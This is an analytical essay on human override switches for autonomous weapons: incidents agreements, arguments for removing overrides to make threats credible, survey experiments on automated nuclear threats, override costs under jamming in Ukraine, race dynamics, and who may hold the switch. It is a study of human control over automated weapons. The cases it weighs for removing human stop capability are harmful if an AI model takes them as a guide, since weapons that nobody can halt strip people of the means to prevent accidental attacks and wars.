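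CNAS outlines a similar agreement for autonomous weapons. Governments would share information about deployments in disputed areas, discuss problems through military channels, and perhaps set up a hotline for incidents as they happen. The rules would cover observable behaviour. For example, if all sides agreed that their autonomous weapons would fire only after coming under fire, a drone that shot first would break the rule whatever its software was meant to do. Governments could also agree to keep such weapons out of certain areas.

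These measures would work best together with an override. After the coastguard vessel sinks, the government could use the hotline to say that nobody ordered the attack and that the other eleven drones are flying home on a stated course. The rival could check the drones' course on radar. Without an override, the government could only apologise. If it recalled the drones without sending the message, the rival might think they were regrouping for another attack.

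Such agreements have a mixed record. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents in the air and at sea continued. Agreements between India and China did not prevent border clashes in 2020. However, CNAS believes the agreements probably reduced the number of deaths, because both sides generally avoided firearms.

Rules also tend to fail when obeying them becomes too dangerous. Before the First World War, the laws of naval warfare restricted attacks on merchant ships. Submarines had to surface to comply, which exposed them to attack, and this led to unrestricted submarine warfare. Navies would face similar pressure in a war if their drones had to let the enemy shoot first. Horowitz therefore expects an agreement to work best in peacetime.

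One country can adopt such rules without waiting for others. Shugart, who wrote CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), told Breaking Defense (2024) that the United States would benefit from clear public rules for its uncrewed vehicles even if no other country followed them. It would probably program its vehicles to follow those rules anyway, and they at least would not add to the confusion.

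Interest in an agreement has been slow to grow. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, called for confidence-building measures on military AI in February 2020 and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, the charity gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether an autonomous incidents agreement was feasible. At a workshop that followed, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the time before. In 2026 Horowitz still described the agreement as something governments could negotiate.

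## How an override can weaken a threat

An override that lets a government call off an attack also lets it back out of a threat. Suppose the government announces that its twelve drones will sink any warship that comes within ten miles of the disputed island. The rival may expect ministers to recall the drones if a warship comes, because sinking it could start a war. If the drones had no override, ministers could not recall them, and the rival might stay away.

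### Tying hands

Tying hands means making a threat believable by making it hard or impossible to back down. For example, a leader can make a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, contrasts this with sinking costs, which means paying for something in advance, such as moving troops to a border. Spending the money shows that leaders care about the dispute, but they remain as free to back down as before.

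*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces much of the idea to Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s. In 1954 the United States threatened to answer even minor attacks on its allies with nuclear war. Because the Soviet Union could strike back, carrying out the threat might have been suicidal, and Moscow had reason to doubt it. Schelling proposed leaving as little room as possible for anyone to decide against carrying out a threat. The extreme case is a machine that retaliates automatically, like the one in the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, on which Schelling advised.

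### What removing the override gains and risks

A rival that cares only about its average gains and losses will defy a threat if:

gain from defying > chance of attack × harm from the attack

In an invented example, the rival gains 30 by sending a warship to the island and loses 100 if the drones attack it, so it sends the ship only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 30 per cent. Because it knows about the override, it puts the chance at 20 per cent, which makes the average loss 20, and it sends the ship. If the government removes the override and the rival now puts the chance at 90 per cent, the average loss is 90 and the ship stays in port.

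The government must also weigh the risk that drones nobody can stop may start a war by accident. Suppose a successful threat is worth 30 to the government and an accidental war would be a loss of 1,000. Removing the override is then worthwhile only if it adds less than a 3 per cent chance of such a war. An added chance of 2 per cent means an average loss of 20, which is less than the 30 gained, while 5 per cent means an average loss of 50.

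Even this narrow margin overstates the case for removing the override, because it assumes that the threat always fails with an override and always works without one. If removal made the rival only 50 percentage points more likely to yield, it would be worth 15, and the break-even point would fall to 1.5 per cent. The risk also accumulates, so 2 per cent a month becomes nearly 6 per cent over a three-month crisis. The government would need to know the risk of an accident to within a percentage point or so, and tests cannot measure it that precisely for a confrontation that has never happened.

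### Weapons on the Korean border

Leys applies the idea to the border between North and South Korea. The American soldiers there are too few to stop an invasion, but their deaths would make it very hard for a president to stay out of the war. Strategists call such a force a tripwire. In his scenario, a Congressional report proposes replacing the soldiers with autonomous sentries, which would save money and spare American lives. But the American public might not demand a response to the destruction of robots, as it would to the deaths of soldiers. South Korea might therefore trust the American promise less and build up its own forces, possibly with nuclear weapons.

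Washington could try to make its promise credible again by programming weapons near the border to strike North Korean targets once enough North Korean troops had crossed. It would also program the weapons to cut all communication with American commanders as soon as a strike was triggered, to convince South Korea that it would not call them off. Leys warns that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could then set the weapons off and start a war that nobody wanted.

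The design removes the override just when people could first see that the weapons had made a mistake. It also leaves a gap in the promise, because a president who sees an invasion coming can still switch the weapons off before they decide to strike. To close that gap, Washington would have to give up the override in peacetime too, when exercises are common and a real invasion is least likely.

A less dangerous solution is to keep some soldiers at the border alongside the robots, which could then still have an override. Leys thinks this might even make the American promise slightly more believable, because the force would fight better and its soldiers could still die.

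### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether people take a nuclear threat more seriously when a computer controls the launch. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions add that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed his order.

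In September 2023, 800 members of the British public each read one version of a Russian threat. Those who read that the threat was automated put the chance that Russia would carry it out about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. Still, between 42 and 47 per cent of respondents supported crossing the line, whichever version they had read.

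*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an automated version of the threat in which a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers dropped the sentence saying this for a study of about 1,060 people in February 2024, because a real system might well include an override. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, by more than 13 points, but they were no longer significantly more willing to back down. This is the closest the experiments come to testing an override, but it is not very close, because respondents weren't told that one existed.

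The third study, in October 2024, surveyed 117 Members of Parliament, who each read both versions in random order. The automated threat reduced their support for crossing the line by about 9 percentage points, a net change of around ten MPs. Yet they put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39 per cent in both cases, and did not rate the risk of an accident significantly higher under the automated threat.

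Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that the results are somewhat inconsistent. They suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer. Or the MPs may have thought that an unprecedented machine would provide a better excuse to give voters for backing down.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the research, also gave the MPs a vague warning that did not mention using nuclear weapons. Replacing it with an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control raised their willingness to back down by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Automating the threat added 0.18. Making the threat explicit therefore had about twice the effect of automating it, and a leader can make an explicit threat without giving up any control.

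The 9-point change looks small next to the risk of an accident. Suppose, crudely, that it meant a government would be 9 percentage points more likely to yield. In the earlier example, where success is worth 30, removing the override would be worth 2.7. An accident risk of 0.3 per cent would outweigh that gain, with an expected loss of 3.

### From nuclear missiles to drones

These results apply only partly to drones, because carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power could destroy the country that made it. The target therefore has good reason to expect a human leader to back down. A computer would carry out the threat regardless of the consequences unless someone programmed it to take them into account. Sinking a warship is dangerous but not suicidal, and governments have done it before. The rival at the island may already believe the threat, in which case removing the override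 would make it little more credible.

An accident would also do less damage. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automating conventional drones is much less risky than automating nuclear launches because drones are far less destructive. If the damage from an accident were 100 instead of 1,000, the break-even risk in the earlier example would rise from 3 to 30 per cent. But if the two governments at the island both have nuclear weapons, a sunk warship could lead to a nuclear war, and 1,000 would be the better estimate of the damage.

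Nobody knows the net effect of these differences, because the experiments did not include a conventional threat. Respondents may also have reacted differently to the idea of a doomsday machine, which is familiar from films, than they would to a patrol boat with missiles.

### Threats that cost little to carry out

Whether a government needs to tie its hands depends partly on how much a war would cost it. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, start from a standard condition. A government is willing to fight if:

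chance of winning × value of what it would win > cost of the war

Suppose a strong state has an 80 per cent chance of winning something worth 50, an expected gain of 40. If it would suffer losses of 60 in a war fought with crewed ships and aircraft, its threat to fight is a bluff. If drones reduce those losses to 20, it would fight. A weak opponent can work this out, so it has reason to believe the threat even if the drones have an override.

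Cheap weapons change much less against an equally powerful opponent. If that opponent can bombard cities, war will remain very destructive whichever weapons fight first. Sending drones then proves little, because a bluffing government could send them too. Sterbenz and Trager expect states facing such opponents to keep using signals that a bluffing government would avoid, above all putting their own soldiers in danger. As machines take over more of the fighting, a willingness to risk lives may become an even stronger sign of resolve.

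Their argument suggests that removing an override would be least useful against a weak opponent, which already has reason to believe the threat. It might make more difference against an equally strong one, but an accidental war with that opponent would also do the most damage.

Sterbenz and Trager expect strong states with cheap weapons to make more threats over minor disputes, because they can now afford to fight over them. They also expect these states to rely more on a reputation for carrying out threats. A government that recalls its drones after threatening to attack may avoid a war but find that nobody believes its next threat. Fear of this could make ministers reluctant to use an override even when it works.

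### Raising the risk by degrees

A government can choose something between full control and none. Schelling (1980) called one such option "the threat that leaves something to chance". In his example, two mountaineers are roped together, and one wants something from the other. A threat to jump would be hard to believe, because both would die. But the climber making the demand can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and step back once the other gives in.

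The navy could do something similar by sending more drones or moving them closer to the rival's ships. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in an accidental war, and the island is worth 30 to the government but 20 to the rival. At a 1 per cent risk of war, each side loses 10 on average and neither gives way. At 2.5 per cent, each loses 25 on average, which is more than the island is worth to the rival but less than it is worth to the government. The rival leaves, and the navy pulls the drones back.

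The example works only because the rival gives up first. Neither side knows how much the other values the island, and if each expects the other to leave soon, both may stay while the risk keeps rising. The example also requires real danger, which an override that always worked in time would remove. But stop orders can fail in many ways, so some danger would probably remain.

Supporters of a fully automatic threat see an advantage in avoiding this contest of nerves. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, explains their reasoning with what Schelling called a "little black box", a device that would launch nuclear weapons by itself. The more automatic the box, the less an opponent gains by testing its owner's will, so the dangerous period may be shorter. Backing down may also be less humiliating when the danger comes from a machine rather than the other leader. But a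 cyberattack or a faked provocation could set the box off, and nobody could then stop it. Johnson concludes that, in AI-enabled warfare, the risks of using chance this way outweigh any likely bargaining benefits.

Fearon advised leaders to tie their hands rather than sink costs when they can, despite the greater risk of war. Reiter argues that in practice governments avoid tying their hands, because they want to be able to stay out of a war they would regret. He finds no case since 1945 in which a state deliberately created a risk of inadvertent escalation to coerce an opponent, and says that fear of such escalation has almost never made an opponent give in. On this view, few leaders would give up an override to make a threat more believable. Reiter accepts that some ways of tying hands would work, but thinks governments avoid them for that very reason.

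### How automatic was Perimeter?

The Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, was built to start retaliation even if the leadership was dead, which might seem to contradict Reiter. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, however, launch authority passed to a person, a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker, after the system's radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors detected a nuclear explosion.

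Writers disagree about how much Perimeter left to the machine. Blair (2014), a former American missile launch officer, writes that it "automated retaliation". He explains that Soviet leaders refused to give generals and admirals conditional authority to launch, as the Americans did, because this clashed with their centralised political culture. According to Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book on AI, an officer in the bunker would still have made the decision. Reiter also denies that Perimeter gave computers the power to start a nuclear war.

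Part of the disagreement may be about different stages of the process. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, writes that the system went on duty in 1985 with three officers in its bunker. On their order, its radio signal could have launched the surviving nuclear missiles even if the missiles' own crews were dead. The retaliation would have been largely automatic once the officers ordered it. Most of these accounts agree that the final decision was left to people.

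Perimeter also had a different purpose from the machine in the British experiments, which protected an invasion. Warfare Sims' *Perimeter, again*, a blog post quoting the magazine *Wired*, reports that two Russian experts believed it was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. If those leaders were sure of striking back even after their deaths, they had less reason to launch early on a warning that might be false. Such a system can make a crisis safer without frightening anyone into concessions.

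### A commitment nobody can see

The Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter during the Cold War, so it could hardly have used the system to frighten the United States. The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* fails to deter an attack for the same reason. A government that secretly removes the override from its drones likewise takes on the whole risk of an accident without gaining any deterrence.

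Announcing that an override has been removed may not convince an opponent, who cannot see from outside whether one exists. Schwartz and Horowitz say a state is very unlikely to share its source code as proof, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. They add that if automation makes threats more effective, governments have a reason to claim it falsely. Spies or intercepted messages may expose the lie, and opponents would then be more suspicious of the next claim.

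Still, an opponent may give in without being sure that the override is gone. In the earlier example, the rival puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent if the drones have an override and 90 per cent if they do not, and it yields once the chance reaches 30 per cent. If it thinks there is an even chance that the government has removed the override, the overall chance of an attack is 55 per cent, halfway between the two, and the rival yields. It would yield even if it thought the chance of removal was only slightly more than one in seven.

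A government willing to lie has a reason to keep the override and claim to have removed it. If the rival believes the claim, the government gets the benefit of an automatic threat without the added risk of an accident. But a rival that expects such lies will give the claim less weight, and may send the warship anyway.

A government could also keep the switch and commit itself politically. The prime minister could promise in public never to recall the drones under pressure, knowing that voters would punish a retreat. The operators could still stop an attack on a fishing boat. But if the drones attacked a warship by mistake, stopping them would look like breaking the promise.

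## What an override costs in speed and combat effectiveness

Apart from any effect on threats, armed forces object to overrides because an override may help them lose if fighting starts. The risk depends largely on the kind of override. A veto window, a pause in which an operator can forbid the shot, delays every attack, while a channel for abort or recall orders delays none.

### Where the costs come from

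Suppose each of the twelve drones waits twenty seconds before every attack so that its operator can veto the shot, even though nobody wants to stop the great majority of attacks. A missile boat at 40 knots covers about 400 metres in that time, which hardly matters to a drone that can follow it. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers six kilometres, and the ship it is aimed at may not survive the wait. The navy can avoid some of this delay by starting the veto period earlier. If a drone needs half a minute to fly into range and the veto period starts as soon as it picks a target, the twenty seconds end before the drone could have fired.

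Any override can also stop an attack that should have gone ahead. The operator may mistake a missile boat for a trawler, or an enemy may send a false stop order. In either case, the boat may escape or shoot first.

A drone can remain ready to receive a recall order for days with little risk of revealing itself, because a radio receiver gives off almost no signal. A veto is riskier because the operator needs pictures of the target to judge it. The drone must transmit them, and an enemy can trace the transmission, which may give away the drone's position just before it attacks.

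Sending pictures from autonomous drones to a human supervisor takes up radio capacity. Supervision also takes people to watch the pictures, though fewer than the three to six that CSIS counts behind a piloted drone strike in Ukraine. If one operator can watch two drones, a navy needs six operators on duty for twelve drones, and eighteen to cover a day in eight-hour shifts.

Finally, an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that must hold its fire without that link can then no longer attack. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) writes that American policy puts an extra burden on units that expect poor communications, because a weapon that needs new instructions and cannot get them must return to base or destroy itself.

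### When an override is worth its costs

Leaving aside staff and equipment, an override pays if:

false attacks × share caught × harm of each > real threats × share missed because of it × harm of each

An override prevents harm by stopping mistaken attacks but causes harm by letting real threats through.

In an invented example, the drones prepare 100 attacks, 2 on harmless vessels and 98 on real threats. Operators use the override to stop 60 per cent of the mistaken attacks, but it also causes the drones to miss 5 per cent of the real threats. In a crisis, a mistaken attack might start a war, so we assign it 500 units of harm. We assign a missed threat only 10, because most of the rival's warships are not about to shoot. The override prevents 2 × 0.6 × 500 = 600 units of harm and causes 98 × 0.05 × 10 = 49.

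In open war, a false attack still kills people, but it can no longer start the war, and a missed threat may well sink a ship. If a false attack has a harm of 20 and a missed threat a harm of 50, the override prevents 2 × 0.6 × 20 = 24 units of harm and adds 98 × 0.05 × 50 = 245. The drones, operators and switch are the same as before, so the change in the political situation alone has turned a large gain into a large loss.

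With these error rates, the override reduces total harm whenever a false attack does more than about four times as much harm as a missed threat. In the crisis, a false attack does fifty times as much, so even careless supervision is worthwhile if operators catch more than about 5 per cent of the mistakes. In the war, catching every mistake would prevent only 40 units of harm, far less than the 245 the override would add. For the override to do as much good as harm there, it would have to make the drones miss only about 0.5 per cent of real threats, rather than 5 per cent. That would be hard to achieve with a veto window, since the wait alone lets some threats through, but it might be possible with a recall channel.

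Less reliable software makes an override more valuable, even in war. Two of the eleven Patriot engagements in 2003, about 18 per cent, were mistaken. If 18 of the 100 attacks in the war example were false, the override would prevent losses of 216 and cause losses of 205. But eleven engagements are too few for a reliable rate, and they do not show what share of mistakes operators would catch.

### Switching modes as a crisis turns to war

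A navy could use a veto window during a crisis and drop it once war begins. It would have good reason to keep the recall channel, which doesn't slow attacks and will be needed for a ceasefire. Deveraux similarly suggests that commanders refine target restrictions for each weapon and each phase of an operation, as they already do with the tables that coordinate artillery and air strikes. His proposed checklist also covers how long a weapon may operate without human contact, a limit that could be shorter in a crisis than in a war.

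Britain once had to modify a weapon to give people more control over it. Its Brimstone missile could search for targets by itself within a "kill box" an operator had chosen. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that this was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force urgently ordered a modification that let a person select the target with a laser. With newer weapons, an order may be enough to increase human control. Just Security reports that some can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous.

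Ministers may have to decide on the switch before they know whether a war has begun. In the example, keeping the override gains 551 if the confrontation is still a crisis (600 − 49) and loses 221 if it is already a war (245 − 24). The two balance when the chance of war is about 71 per cent:

0.71 × 221 ≈ 0.29 × 551

Ministers who think war is slightly more likely than not should therefore still keep the override. The figure depends on invented values for the harms, but the reasoning holds whenever a false attack in a crisis would be much worse than a missed threat in a war.

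Switching between modes has its own dangers. If the rival learns that the drones no longer wait for a veto, it may conclude that an attack is coming and shoot first. Crews may lose track of which mode they are in, as the Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 apparently did. And a drone that is out of contact when the fighting stops will stay in its wartime mode unless a preset limit ends that mode.

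### What jamming has done to drones in Ukraine

Ukraine provides the best evidence of the harm from depending on a radio link. If jamming cuts the link between a piloted drone and its pilot, the drone usually crashes. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which relays a Reuters report from late 2025, puts the number of drones lost this way in the thousands.

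Engineers have responded with software that steers the drone through its final approach. The pilot first locks the drone on to a vehicle, and the software then keeps it on course even if the radio link fails. In March 2025 Breaking Defense reported that the software worked over the last 100 to 1,000 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in roughly 4 to 36 seconds.

CSIS's March 2025 report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, says that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, and that units using it can often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The two claims roughly agree, since a 15 per cent success rate means nearly seven drones for each success and 75 per cent means between one and two.

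These figures come from a study based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology. A strike counts as successful in them if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Individual pilots have given similar accounts. One, who used the call sign Mex, told Reuters that he had hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and could not have done it without the software.

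AI-guided drones were rare at first. Of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, only about 10,000 (roughly one in 200) definitely used AI guidance. In June 2025, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) described Russia and Ukraine as racing to develop such drones, partly to get around jamming. By July 2026 they were common. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), AI guidance spread widely to short-range drones in 2025 and to longer-range, fixed-wing ones in 2026. In spring 2026, the longer-range drones began relentless attacks on Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

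Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person still picks the target. But the pilot loses the chance to abort during the final approach if jamming has cut the link. The next step would be to let the software pick the target as well, as the Russian V2U reportedly does. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's website, repeats an unconfirmed report that a Ukrainian swarm did this near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. The Ukrainian government denies having such weapons. In 2025 CSIS found that people still decided whether to attack and could override the software.

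The jump in hit rates comes from no longer steering the drone by radio all the way to the target, not from removing the override. A drone that finishes its attack without a link, but breaks off if it receives an abort order, should hit about as often as one that ignores such orders. An override would greatly reduce hit rates only if the drone had to break off whenever it lost contact, because jamming could then defeat it as easily as an ordinary drone. Under heavy jamming, a military can therefore have either an abort channel that barely reduces hit rates but seldom works, or a strict rule that preserves control but wastes most of the drones.

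Ukraine is also fighting an open war for its survival, with too few soldiers. Missing a target there does much more harm than it would at the disputed island, so the Ukrainian evidence does not show that a navy in a crisis should make the same choice.

### The race to drop overrides

Two governments may each give up an override that both would rather keep, because each fears being slower than the other. The table shows the two governments' choice at the island. Each cell lists the government's payoff first and its rival's second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

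| | Rival keeps its override | Rival drops its override |
|---|---|---|
| **Government keeps its override** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Government drops its override** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival keeps its override, the government gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops its override, the government gets 1 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping it. The government does better by dropping its override whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both drop their overrides and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

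The result depends on how much a government gains by being the only one to drop its override. Its drones would be faster, but they might also start a war by accident. If this risk reduces the payoff from 4 to 2, the government does best by keeping its override as long as the rival keeps its own. It would drop the override only if it expected the rival to do so. With these numbers, it should keep the override if it thinks the rival will more likely than not keep its own.

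This second version seems closer to a crisis. In the earlier example, the override prevented 600 units of harm and caused 49, so the government had no reason to drop it. Suppose the rival drops its own override and its drones start to shoot sooner, so that waiting does more damage. If the share of missed threats rose from 5 to 20 per cent and the harm from each rose from 10 to 40, the override would cause 784 units of harm and still prevent only 600, and the government would be right to drop it.

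Proof that the rival has kept its override would solve the problem in the second version. In a prisoner's dilemma, proof alone would not help, because each side would still gain by dropping its override. The two governments would also need a penalty, such as an understanding that if one side drops its override, the other will follow. Proof is hard to get in either case, because an opponent cannot see an override from outside. A weapon restrained only by policy is even harder to check, since its owner could change the policy a day after an inspection.

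Reducing the speed and combat effectiveness lost to overrides would help in both versions. A government gains little speed by removing a recall channel that doesn't delay attacks. It also has less to fear from a faster opponent if its forces can keep working after losing a few drones, as the swarm in Leys's border example could.

It is unclear how far such a race has begun. Schogol, a journalist at the military news site Task & Purpose, quotes the retired American general Ross Coffman as saying that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. Coffman's example is a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically, but it is unclear whether a person could stop it. CSIS argued in 2026 that Russia learns from every use of its autonomous drones and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". However, it recommends that the United States experiment in its own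 military exercises, where an override would do little harm. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, accepts that the military value of autonomy makes restraint difficult, but concludes that the strategic and ethical risks outweigh that value.

### The revised American targeting doctrine

The United States may already have given up some human control to gain speed. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April. According to Amoussou's French-language account of the report, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), the new version opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets.

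The Pentagon has not published the text. According to Wondrasek, it covers "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and presents them as an evolution from today's human-in-the-loop systems. One aim is to "increase the tempo of operations". The text reportedly also contains a warning against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

If the quotations are accurate, the doctrine allows humans to go from approving attacks to monitoring them. Wondrasek takes monitoring to include the power to veto an attack, perhaps within seconds. The quotations do not settle this, since a person can monitor a system without being able to stop it.

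A Defense Department official gave a different impression in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from the same month, saying that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both accounts could be true if the Pentagon does not regard every attack as a critical decision, or if the doctrine describes systems the Pentagon does not yet use. Congress has also sent a mixed message. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee emphasised human judgment in its June 2026 defence bill while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

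In a crisis, the most important questions are whether commanders can restore the approval requirement and whether they would remember to. A doctrine suited to war against a well-armed enemy could be dangerous on a patrol around a disputed island.

### How much control for which mission

In Open to Debate's recorded debate *Wartime Kill Switch* (2025), the writer and former Marine Elliot Ackerman and Laura Walker McDonald of the International Committee of the Red Cross argued for human control right up to the moment of impact. Supporters of this position argue that only people can bring moral reasoning and responsibility to a decision to kill. Such control would also help in crisis management, because an operator could react to news that arrives seconds before a strike. But it reduces combat effectiveness the most, as the low hit rates of radio-controlled drones in Ukraine show.

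Horowitz and Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, instead defended letting a weapon carry out its mission once a person has activated it. Advocates of this view say precise, unemotional machines could be more humane than the cruder weapons of the past.

Deveraux argues for weapons without live supervision. In his view, a human is always in the loop because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide where and when to use it. He would require trained and certified operators, a commander with clear authority to release the weapon, restrictions suited to the mission, and an investigation when something goes wrong. He adds that if only the highest officials could release such weapons, a tactical tool would become a strategic one that commanders could seldom use.

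These requirements would prevent many careless launches, but nearly all of them apply before launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise a similar Dutch approach for this reason. They argue that planning may be enough for an attack on a known military target, but not for a weapon that searches for targets while conditions change. Deveraux's proposals partly address this problem. He considers restricting the use of autonomous weapons where an unintended attack could have strategic implications, as almost any attack in a crisis could.

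Critics doubt that governments would keep to such restrictions. In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected the AI company Anthropic's conditions, after Anthropic had refused to let its products be used in fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats this as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

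Amoroso and Tamburrini would vary the degree of human control according to what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. By default, a person would choose every target, with or without suggestions from software. States could agree on exceptions. For a planned attack on a known target, or in a place without civilians such as a desert or the high seas, software could select the target and a person would approve it. A veto would be enough only for weapons that defend against objects, such as a Phalanx shooting at missiles. Weapons that nobody can stop after activation would be unacceptable, except perhaps within very narrow limits of time and space.

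Under these rules, the twelve drones could not rely on an override alone, because missile boats have crews. States might agree to let an operator approve targets that the software had selected if no other boats were nearby, but a person would have to choose each target if there were fishing boats in the area.

One reason for this strictness is that software makes different mistakes from people. In tests with deliberately misleading images, programs have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A person would easily spot such errors, so human control can be useful even if the software is more accurate on average. Amoroso and Tamburrini also argue that automation bias gets worse when a person can only override decisions a machine has already made. If so, operators with only a veto might catch far fewer than the 60 per cent of mistakes assumed in the example.

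Their scheme is based on law and ethics and does not distinguish between a crisis and a war. They note that it would help prevent accidental wars, because it ties the pace of most attacks to human reaction times. The calculation above suggests that the level of control should also depend on when a navy uses a weapon, and be stricter in a crisis than in open war. But governments could abuse such a rule by declaring that war had already begun when they wanted faster drones.

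## Who controls the override, and what rules require

Ministers decide whether a confrontation counts as a crisis or a war, but most attacks are over before a minister hears of them. A government therefore has to choose in advance who may use the override.

### The operator, the commander and the head of government

If a drone gives twenty seconds' warning before it fires, only its operator can veto the shot in time. But the operator may know nothing about the diplomacy between the two countries. For example, their foreign ministers may have agreed an hour earlier to let the rival's boats pick up survivors, and the news may not have reached the control room.

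A field commander sees all twelve drones and the crewed ships near them, and can judge whether a recall would leave those ships exposed. But the commander is also responsible for the ships' safety, and so has a reason to keep the drones firing when diplomats would prefer a pause. In the American military, the combatant commanders, who run operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, are responsible for using such weapons. The Pentagon is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes its mission statement, which mostly concerns building and sustaining drones. The statement leaves open whether the new headquarters or the regional commander could recall the drones in a crisis.

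The head of government knows what negotiators have promised and is best placed to give the rival an assurance. Giving this person the override suits recall and deactivation, which can usually wait a few minutes, but not a veto.

Several people can hold the switch at once, and then it matters whether one of them can stop an attack alone. Suppose the operator, a captain and an admiral each recognise half of all mistaken attacks in time, independently of each other:

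share stopped if any one of them can stop an attack = 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 per cent

share stopped if all three must agree = 0.5³ = 12.5 per cent

Suppose each of the three override holders would independently and wrongly stop 2 per cent of correct attacks. If any one of them can stop an attack, together they block 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent, of the correct ones. If all three must agree to stop an attack, they block almost none.

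Suppose that 2 of 100 attacks are mistaken. With the harms assumed earlier for a crisis, 500 units for a mistaken attack and 10 for a missed threat, letting any one of three people stop an attack prevents about 817 units of harm on balance, against 125 if all three must agree to stop it. With the wartime harms of 20 and 50, letting any one person stop an attack does about 253 units more harm than good, while requiring all three to agree still prevents 5. In practice the gap would be narrower, because the three would be looking at much the same information and making many of the same mistakes. But a navy in a crisis still has good reason to let anyone in the chain stop an attack, as one officer's refusal did on the submarine B-59, and to require a senior officer's permission to resume.

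### An ally or a supplier with a switch

An ally may want a switch because it could be drawn into the war, for example if the drones fly from its airfield and the rival bombs it. American-built Thor nuclear missiles, stationed in Britain from 1959 to 1963, offer a precedent. Launching one required a British and an American officer each to turn a key. An override would give the ally less control than prior approval, since the ally would have to notice the problem and act in time. It would also give the rival a second government to pressure. If the rival knows the ally is nervous, the threat to sink warships near the island becomes less believable.

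A company can end up with an override switch that nobody planned, for example because the drones use its satellites or servers. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, who runs the company, said he refused because SpaceX would have been complicit in a major escalation. People who feared a wider war could welcome that decision, but Musk had no part in the diplomacy and answered to no voters. The refusal also meant that Ukraine could not rely on the service for its next operation.

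A supplier has one advantage over the navy, because it may hear of a fault first. If another customer's drones start mistaking trawlers for missile boats, the supplier can warn every navy that uses the same software. A warning is enough, because the navy can then check that no crewed ship depends on its drones and deactivate them itself.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It sets requirements for design, testing and approval, and Breaking Defense reported at the time that it prohibits no particular weapon.

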